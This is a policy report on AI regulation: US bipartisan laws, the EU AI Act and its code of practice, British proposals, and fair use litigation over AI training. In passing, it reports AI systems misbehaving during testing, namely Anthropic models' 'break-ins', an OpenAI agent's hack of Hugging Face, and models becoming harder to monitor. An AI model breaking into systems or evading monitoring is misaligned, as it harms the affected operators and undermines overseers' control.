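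California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules cover fewer systems, because a system must substantially replace human decision-making, and that they exempt many smaller businesses. Colorado also covers software that only assists a decision, if it affects the outcome. But California generally gives the people it covers more protection, since businesses must let them either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can reverse the result.

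### The order against "woke AI"

Federal officials remained interested in bias but turned to ideological bias. On the day he published the Action Plan, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

Its supporters see political slant as a defect in the product. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, when asked for pictures of them. An agency that relied on such a model could receive false information because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. Some supporters made a broader political argument. NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders* quotes Trump urging companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology". Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice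 Department's Civil Rights Division, later accused Colorado of using its law to coerce companies into promoting a "radical, far left worldview".

Neutrality is harder to judge than factual accuracy. Anyone can check the date a model gives for a battle, but people disagree about what a neutral answer on abortion or immigration would contain. Officials might therefore call an answer biased because they dislike it.

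The order produced a limited duty for companies that sell language models to the government, which agencies enforce through their contracts. The duty does not protect job applicants from biased hiring software.

### Sexual deepfakes, chatbots and children

The Take It Down Act best supports the partisan explanation. The law criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, call the law's passage a "resounding demonstration of bipartisan cooperation". Melania Trump campaigned for it, and her husband signed it on 19 May 2025.

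Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to let people request the removal of such images. They must take down an image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, as Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this part of the law and can seek up to $53,088 for each violation.

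The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints when the duty began. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that with AI "anyone can be targeted" and stressed the danger to children. A week earlier, the agency had written to major platforms to remind them of the deadline, according to the National Law Review (2026). It then warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC believed these companies had no process for victims to request removal. *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) adds that the agency was investigating violations. A warning letter is weaker than a fine, but no other new duty in this section has had as much enforcement.

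The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups opposed the bill before it passed. They feared that a 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful images without checking them, and that people would file false requests to remove material they disliked. The danger is real because a platform can be penalized for leaving an illegal image up but not for deleting a legal one. Supporters could answer that an intimate image can spread so quickly that a slower process would do little to help the victim.

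Governments, mostly US states, also imposed binding duties on operators of companion chatbots. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York leaves enforcement of its similar law to the attorney general. Colorado passed its own chatbot law in 2026, and the office writing the rules for it must also write the rules on automated decisions.

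The right to sue may matter as much as what the law requires. A Californian family can sue without first persuading an official to take up its case, but someone in Colorado who gets no explanation for a rejected loan application depends on the attorney general to act.

### Privacy without a general federal law

The partisan explanation fits privacy least well. Members of both parties have proposed general federal privacy laws over several years, but none has passed. The proposals appear to have failed because legislators disagree, mainly about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue.

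State legislators do not always choose more privacy either. In the session that passed the new decision law, Colorado's legislature shelved three bills to restrict police access to data that could identify people. One would have stopped government bodies from looking up where licence-plate cameras had recorded a car, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*.

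Without a general law, the FTC relies largely on its long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that in 2026 the commission was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

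The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A subpoena requires a company to answer questions, but it is not a finding that the company broke the law. The FTC can accuse a company of deception if it trains on users' conversations after promising not to, but if the company openly announces the practice, the FTC would have to show that the practice itself is unfair, which is harder.

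### How well partisanship explains the results

| Subject | Position of the parties in Washington | New federal duty | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and election deepfakes | Divided | None | Election officials, under older law; some states |
| Discrimination by software | Divided | None | Courts and agencies, under civil rights law; Colorado from 2027 |
| Political slant in AI | A priority of the administration | Terms for federal suppliers | The agencies that buy AI |
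| Sexual deepfakes | United | Criminal ban and removal within 48 hours | Prosecutors and the FTC |
| General privacy | United on the problem, divided on the remedy | None | States; the FTC, under older law |
| Fraud using AI | Largely united | Higher fines proposed but not passed | Prosecutors and the FTC, under older law |

The two subjects that divided opinion led to no federal duty, as the explanation predicts. But only one of the three subjects with broad support clearly gained a law. Action against fraud had support in both parties, but the higher fines in the June draft of the Great American AI Act were still a proposal in December. However, Trump's executive order of June 2026 told agencies to prioritize cybercrime that uses AI. Fraud was already illegal, so legislators may have felt less need for a new law. Six subjects are too few to establish a rule.

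Bipartisan support seems to help most when a harm has an obvious victim and a remedy that is easy to describe. A platform can delete a fake nude image, but nobody has an equally simple way to remove bias from a hiring program, and employers throughout the economy would bear the cost. American courts also give political speech especially strong constitutional protection, so a ban on election deepfakes would face legal trouble even if all of Congress supported it.

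### A British committee's broader plan

In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both houses of Parliament, has proposed dealing with present harms and catastrophic risk in one law. In a report published on 14 September 2026, the committee concluded that British law cannot protect people from harms that AI already causes, and it made 20 recommendations. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main ones.

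The committee wants an AI bill that regulates riskier systems more strictly, drawing on the European Union's approach. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could offer or use them. Both developers and users would have to check for harm, and organisations would have to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. An independent regulator could take a system off the market.

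The proposed bans cover software that infers people's emotions, the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data, and very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control. The committee evidently thought it could protect both people whom software treats unfairly today and people whom a future system might endanger. The government, by contrast, dropped bias from the AI Security Institute's remit in 2025.

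None of this is binding yet. In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced an AI bill. It had two months to respond to the committee and could reject every recommendation.

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). In February, regulators told the committee that statutory powers alone would not be enough, and asked for more funding and closer cooperation.

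## How does the European Union put all these risks into one law?

The European Union's AI Act already deals with both unfair software and dangerous models, as the British committee recommends, and it also covers copyright. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It binds companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and many of the organisations that use it there.

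### Four sets of rules

| Layer | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions at work | Nobody may supply or use them | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Analysing CVs, marking exams, assessing loan applications | Risk management, good data, human oversight | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
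| Uses that need disclosure | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Documentation and copyright duties for all, safety duties for the most powerful | August 2025 |

The first three layers depend on what an AI system is for. A language model that writes birthday poems raises few legal questions, but a program that uses the same model to rank job applicants is high-risk. The rules on general-purpose models apply to the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

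Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Open-source developers can skip most of the documentation but not the copyright duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires its provider to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

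The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in the FRONTIER Act. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model learns from. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, which is over it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Critics pointed out that FRONTIER lacks this power.

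Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. Its legal definition includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so large-scale discrimination by a popular chatbot could in principle count.

### Who put each concern into the Act

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal borrowed from product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a lift or a toy meets safety requirements before selling it, and used the same method to protect fundamental rights. It included bans, a list of high-risk uses and disclosure duties, but no specific rules on general-purpose models or copyright.

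The European Parliament strengthened the protection of rights. In June 2023 it voted for wider bans and for requiring organisations to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before using it. Digital rights groups had campaigned for both. In the final Act, the duty to carry out this assessment falls mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers.

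A few months after ChatGPT's release, members of Parliament also added a duty to publish a summary of copyrighted training material, which organisations of authors and performers lobbied to keep. The Council, where national governments negotiate, had agreed its own version of the law in December 2022 without that duty.

The Council was the first to propose rules on general-purpose AI, and Parliament developed them into specific duties on the underlying models. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups lobbying for such rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties with self-regulation through codes of conduct, after two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, argued against binding rules. Negotiators compromised that December. They gave all models fairly light duties and applied the safety duties only to the largest, which at the time were probably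 GPT-4 and very few others.

It is easier to establish who proposed each part of the Act than how far lobbying changed the text. But each concern had its own sponsors, and legislators didn't have to drop one to add another. A member of Parliament who cared only about protecting authors could vote for the same law as one who feared losing control of an AI model. This counts against the claim that one concern displaces another, at least for the drafting of the Act.

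### What companies would and would not sign

The articles on models are short, so the Act provides for a code of practice that explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted the code's three chapters, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

Companies that accept the transparency chapter fill in a standard form about each model for regulators and for businesses that build on it. Under the copyright chapter, they promise not to bypass paywalls or collect data from known pirate sites, and to obey machine-readable objections from rights holders. They must also accept complaints and try to stop their models from reproducing protected works.

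The safety and security chapter is by far the longest and applies only to models with systemic risk. A company writes a framework that sets out how it will test for severe risks and what level of risk it considers unacceptable. It then reports its results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. After a serious incident, it has two to fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

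Under this chapter, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first draft, from November 2024, also included large-scale discrimination. The drafters later moved it to a list of risks that companies need only consider, but kept the catastrophic risks mandatory. This change is better evidence that catastrophic risks displace present harms than most of what critics cited in 2023. The drafters could answer that the Act's high-risk rules already dealt with discrimination, though legislators have since delayed those rules.

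Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Google signed but warned that parts of the code departed from EU copyright law or could expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright part an overreach.

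xAI's choice suggests that it found the copyright commitments more costly than the safety ones, although the safety chapter asks for far more paperwork. One likely reason is that a developer writes its own safety framework and has a large say in what counts as acceptable risk. The copyright commitments restrict the supply of data for every model it trains, and a record of that data could help someone sue. But the Act binds xAI on copyright whether it signs or not, so its refusal shows only what it thought of the code's additional demands. Musk had also warned about catastrophic AI risk for years, and would have found it awkward to reject the safety chapter.

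Companies' behavior since then is better evidence. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none.

### High-risk rules late, model rules on time

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying several digital laws, including the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that companies using AI to analyse CVs or assess loan applications would get more than an extra year to comply. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May 2026. The resulting regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

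Those rules now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights will also start in December 2027. The official reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. Until then, a woman rejected by a biased hiring program must rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws.

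The package did not postpone the duties on models or the Commission's power to enforce them. It also addressed one present harm by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that companies gained wider legal grounds to process personal data when they look for bias. This could help expose discrimination, but it somewhat weakens privacy.

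Practical readiness explains better than displacement why the EU delayed its rules against discrimination while its rules against catastrophe arrived on time. The copyright duties also stayed on schedule, and they have nothing to do with catastrophe. The rules on models affect a fairly small number of developers, who already had a finished code to follow. The high-risk rules affect businesses throughout the economy, which were still waiting for standards, so many more businesses had reason to support a delay. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 cannot explain why the model rules survived, because negotiators had made their deal before the incidents became public.

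### Four months of questions

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, test their models, order them to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for when these fail. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

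The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model. The office also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor a model after release.

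More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal enquiries. The copyright duties bind every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety duties bind only a few, and Virkkunen said the AI Office had already been in close contact with some of those few. The copyright questions therefore do not show that the office cared more about copyright than about safety.

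The summer's incidents then drew attention to catastrophic risk. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about Anthropic's break-ins and an OpenAI agent's hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

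*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One probable difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models on the European market, whereas the break-ins happened during the developers' own tests. If the Act does not cover such incidents, the law could be weakest when a new model is least understood.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter in which three research and campaign groups urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups pointed out that the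 strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, had itself lobbied for rules on these models.

By early December, the only known enforcement was requests for information, with no fines or recalls. Four months is too short to call that a failure. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the office five years to fine a company. Each of six investigative steps could restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

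The Commission has used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, against one present harm. In January 2026 it opened an investigation under that law into the social network X, after sexualised images made with xAI's Grok appeared there. The AI Act's own ban on such tools was then almost a year away.

### The opt-out and its problems

The EU's rules on copying for AI training come from a 2019 copyright directive, on which the AI Act relies. The directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, including for profit, unless the rights holder has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Britain later used this opt-out as a model for its own proposals.

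The usual way to object is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. Signatories of the code promise to obey it. But a photographer can edit the file only on her own site. If a newspaper or a fan posts her picture on another site, that site's owner controls the file there.

A label inside the image file would travel with the picture, but *Copyright & AI* (2026), from a project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objects that websites routinely strip such labels and that anyone can alter them. Both methods therefore fail some creators. The Commission examined seven opt-out systems in 2026, but it postponed its second workshop after participants disagreed at the first in June. The association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade groups from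 the workshops.

### What the Commission asked in autumn 2026

On 10 March 2026, Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution calling for stronger rules. The Commission responded with a call for evidence in May and a more detailed consultation from 29 September to 3 November. Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules* reports that the Commission wanted to improve creators' pay while making it easier for AI companies to use protected works. The questionnaire also covered licensing, enforcement, AI imitations of performers, and unrelated subjects such as pirated sports broadcasts. A legislative proposal could follow in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

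Rights holders want a law that guarantees payment. On 20 November Germany and 14 other member states asked the Commission to propose one as soon as possible. GESAC, which represents Europe's collecting societies, called this "a strong signal", and Tobias Holzmüller, head of the German music society GEMA, welcomed action against what he considers theft (Schlinger, 2026, *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*). Collecting societies gather and distribute licence fees, so compulsory payment would bring them business and help their members.

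Most of the technology industry prefers to keep the present exception. ITIF, a US think tank partly funded by technology companies, insists in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) on separating what goes into a model from what comes out. It accepts proportionate transparency about training data and a narrow remedy for performers whom AI imitates.

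The most detailed economic case comes from *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a study for the Lisbon Council think tank that Meta paid for. It estimates that unrestricted mining could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's economic output by 2035. The opt-out would lose €258 billion of that gain but preserve €942 billion compared with an opt-in system, which would require permission in advance. These two figures add up to the full €1.2 trillion, so the comparison assigns none of the gain to opt-in. The €942 billion therefore depends heavily on how much a licensing requirement would slow AI, which nobody has observed in Europe.

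Mistral broke with the larger companies by calling for a levy. Open Future, a group that promotes open access to knowledge, turns this idea into a detailed plan in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026). Companies that sell access to models in the EU would pay a percentage of that revenue into a fund, wherever they trained the models. Most of the money would go to creators and other rights holders, and a fixed share would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and similar bodies. In return, rights holders could no longer opt out of AI training for anything they had made publicly available.

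Open Future leaves the rate undecided. A rate of 2 per cent on €20 billion in revenue would give the fund €400 million. If three-quarters of that went to a million rights holders, each would get €300 on average. The group names no funder for the paper, but it consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two European developers that could gain from replacing thousands of separate negotiations with one payment.

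In *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons, which writes free licences for sharing creative work, proposes instead to repair the opt-out with an agreed standard and an EU register of objections. It also supports a levy, but the money would fund open information in general, and individual creators would have no right to payment. Under this plan, an illustrator could keep companies from training on her drawings but would get nothing if they used them. Under Open Future's plan, she would be paid but could refuse only by putting her drawings behind a paywall or another barrier, where fewer clients would find them.

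## Why has US policy on AI and copyright been left mostly to the courts?

The United States has no statute on when companies may copy works for computer analysis. The European Union adopted rules on this in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. US judges are deciding case by case whether AI training is lawful, using the fair use doctrine that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act in 1976. Members of Congress have proposed several laws, but none has passed. The Trump administration has asked Congress to leave fair use to the judges and has urged one judge to side with OpenAI.

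### Where copyright policy is made

Most of the federal plans for frontier models would assign work to the Commerce Department, and the senators negotiating over them include the chair of the Commerce Committee. Most copyright bills instead go to the House and Senate judiciary committees, and the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers works and advises legislators. When a copyright owner sues a company, the courts decide whether it has infringed.

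This separation lets creators sue without first persuading legislators that their problem matters, and judges do not have to put off work on catastrophic risk to hear their cases. Catastrophic risk is therefore unlikely to have displaced copyright disputes by taking up the time of the people who handle them.

The same separation makes it easy for legislators to postpone copyright, because they can say the courts are already dealing with it. People drafting broad AI bills can also leave it to the judiciary committees. Trahan and Obernolte may have done so, though they may also have feared that a fight between publishers and technology companies would lose them votes.

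The judiciary committees have shown some interest in AI and copyright. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI training in July 2025, described in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026). Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer, accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of "the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history". The novelist David Baldacci said he felt that someone had stolen everything he had ever created. On the same panel, the law professor Lee (2025) described training as a way of finding statistical relationships among words, which lets a model translate, do research and write. The subcommittee usually handles crime and counterterrorism, so the hearing probably happened more because of its chair, Josh Hawley, than because of any settled plan for copyright.

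### What the judges have decided

Of the four fair use factors, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original have mattered most in the AI cases. Judges call a use "transformative" if it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original, and a transformative use is more likely to be fair. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco agreed about the purpose of AI training but disagreed about its effect on the market.

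In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup found the training "transformative—spectacularly so", a phrase the U.S. Department of Justice repeats in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). He thought it would be "unthinkable" to charge people for a book each time they drew on it to write something new. The training had not put copies or close imitations of the authors' books before the public, so he saw no market harm of the kind that copyright prevents. But Alsup judged each use separately, and he held that Anthropic's downloading of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use.

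In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also called training highly transformative and ruled for the company. But he expected that developers would generally have to pay copyright holders, because a model trained on books could flood the market with competing books and leave people with less reason to write. The thirteen authors who sued Meta lost because they had barely raised this theory, which lawyers call market dilution, and offered no good evidence for it. Chhabria's remarks on dilution were therefore dicta, comments that did not decide the case and do not bind other judges.

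Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 books a year, and her sales fall to 7,000 after AI-written romances fill the online shops. None of them copies her characters, plots or sentences. The 3,000 lost sales would not count under Alsup's reasoning, since copyright does not protect an author from competition as such. They could decide the case under Chhabria's reasoning if the novelist can prove that the model caused them, but that would be hard for a single novelist because her sales might have fallen for many other reasons. Chhabria acknowledged that market dilution had never made a difference in a case before. Book publishers have since made it central to lawsuits against Google and Meta, according to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026).

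The Law360 report *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The case concerned a simpler kind of AI, a search engine built by the start-up ROSS Intelligence. It answered plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million judgments, which anyone may copy. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment.

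To train its legal search tool, ROSS hired a company that produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to write the questions. ROSS advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms switched to ROSS, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026).

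ROSS had already lost in the trial court. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, Bibas (2025) revised his 2023 opinion and found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. ROSS pointed out that its users never saw the headnotes, because its software had turned them into numbers. Courts had excused such hidden copying before, but Bibas rejected the comparison, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) found little explanation of why ROSS differed from Google Books, which also copies whole works so that people can search them.

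Bibas counted the other two factors in ROSS's favour because headnotes involve little creativity and ROSS did not show them to the public. ROSS still lost because of its purpose and its effect on the market. Bibas included a potential market for legal data to train AI in that market.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the ruling. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS had used protected material for a highly similar purpose to compete directly with its owner. ROSS had conceded at the June hearing that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

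The judges distinguished ROSS's software from generative AI because the software only returned existing passages and created no new expression. ROSS therefore could not use the argument that had worked in both California cases, that training produces a tool for making new things.

Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reach of this reasoning almost immediately. A newspaper could argue that a chatbot answering questions about the news competes with it much as ROSS competed with Westlaw. The developer would reply that its chatbot also translates letters and writes software. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, says the ruling is bad news for AI companies.

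Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges were wrong even about ROSS because they misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. There may be few ways to summarise a point of law in a sentence or two. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in New York or California, where authors and publishers have brought most of the large cases.

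### How the administration took a side

The Copyright Office released the government's most detailed study of AI training in May 2025, as a pre-publication report. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, depending on what a company copied, where it got the material and what it did with the results. It supported a version of the dilution theory a month before Chhabria did. But the office advised against government intervention for the time being, because a licensing market was developing.

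Trump dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, within days of the report's release. The timing suggested that the report was the reason, but she may have lost her post in a wider change of leadership, since Trump had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, just before the report came out. Perlmutter sued to keep her post, and the case was still going on in September 2026, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*.

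At the launch of the AI Action Plan that July, Trump compared training a model to a person reading a book. He argued that no AI programme could succeed if it had to pay for every article and book it learned from, and that China was not paying.

The White House turned this view into advice to Congress in its March 2026 framework. Giella quotes the copyright passage, in which the administration "believes" that training on copyrighted material is lawful, acknowledges that others disagree and "supports allowing the Courts to resolve this issue". It asked Congress not to do anything that would affect the courts' decision, but invited it to protect people against unauthorised digital replicas (AI-made imitations of their voice or likeness).

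The framework also suggested letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies. At present, illustrators who agreed on a single price for their work might break antitrust law. But the administration did not want Congress to specify when a company needs a licence. That would leave the illustrators in a weak position, because a company that expects to copy their work legally for free has little reason to pay.

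On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department went further and filed a 20-page statement of interest in the combined New York lawsuits against OpenAI, whose plaintiffs include the New York Times. It appears to be the federal government's first direct intervention in the training cases, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The department did not need permission to file, and Judge Sidney Stein is free to ignore the statement.

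Industry had asked for help of this kind. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group backed by large technology companies, wanted the government to oppose large class actions and heavy damages. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so damages in a class action covering a million works would be at least $750 million and could in theory reach $150 billion. The request alone is weak evidence that lobbying produced the brief, since Trump had already expressed the same view in July 2025.

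The U.S. Department of Justice's legal argument depends on separating training from what a model later produces. The department contends that training cannot replace anyone's article because it shows nothing to the public. On this view, a court can separately judge any chatbot output that reproduces an article, but copyright law offers no remedy for a competing article that copies nothing protected. The department calls Chhabria's dilution theory "deeply flawed" and gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It claims that, on Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway money for everything she published. Chhabria's supporters could answer that Didion, unlike an AI model, could not write a million books a year.

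Sag agrees with most of this but finds the separation too strict. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories that closely copy J. K. Rowling's characters and plots. He thinks it would be artificial to ignore those stories when judging whether the training was fair.

The department's policy reasons resemble Trump's. It argues that AI helps national security, and that compulsory licences would handicap American companies against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American copyright. It also warns that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, most of which would go to "old mainstream media companies". The warning about affordability is plausible if licences require a large upfront payment, but weaker against a levy on revenue like the one Open Future proposes in Europe, since a small developer would pay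 little.

In a footnote to its brief, the Justice Department takes no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible. Fischer and Flynn report that Vivek Shah, who runs the publisher Ziff Davis, calls the argument muddled for that reason. Their sources also say the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The administration evidently treated AI training as a question of national competitiveness and gave the specialist agencies little say. In Techdirt's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), a long-time supporter of fair use agrees with the legal argument but argues that this Justice Department has no credibility.

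### Deferring to judges while arguing before them

An administration can want judges to decide a question and still tell them what it thinks. This administration had already stated its opinion in the framework, and it asked Congress, not the executive branch, to stay out. The government also has a legitimate interest in how courts interpret federal law.

The US government's reasons for leaving the matter to judges are hard to reconcile. In its brief, the Department of Justice quotes a 1976 House report in which legislators declined to "freeze" fair use in a statute and left courts free to adapt it to new technology. The brief then objects to Judge Chhabria's adaptation of fair use to AI, arguing that only Congress should decide on "a wholesale rewriting of copyright principles". By that argument, an author who believes that AI has changed the economics of writing enough to justify a new rule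 would have to persuade Congress. But the White House's framework asks Congress to wait for the courts and do nothing that would affect the result.

The administration could argue that courts should first establish what the current law means, and Congress can change it afterwards. The framework does advise Congress to monitor the courts and consider whether creators need more protection. This position is coherent, but waiting benefits developers, who can keep training their models in the meantime.

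The administration's deference to the courts may depend partly on the ruling it expects. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who signed the brief, wrote that the administration "will never let our Nation be at a disadvantage" because of a mistaken view of copyright, according to Waldvogel (2026), in *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*. This suggests that if the Supreme Court eventually ruled against OpenAI and held that training requires a licence, the administration would ask Congress to overturn the ruling rather than accept it.

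Judges may not give the policy arguments much weight. Sag would be surprised if a court cited them as its reason for interpreting fair use a particular way, though he thinks they could have some unstated influence. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that ROSS made a similar argument in March 2026, telling the Third Circuit that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. ROSS lost, but as a defunct start-up it has less authority on national security than the government does.

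### What the bills would do

Legislators had proposed several laws on training and digital replicas before the White House asked them to leave fair use alone.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Would it decide when training needs permission? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
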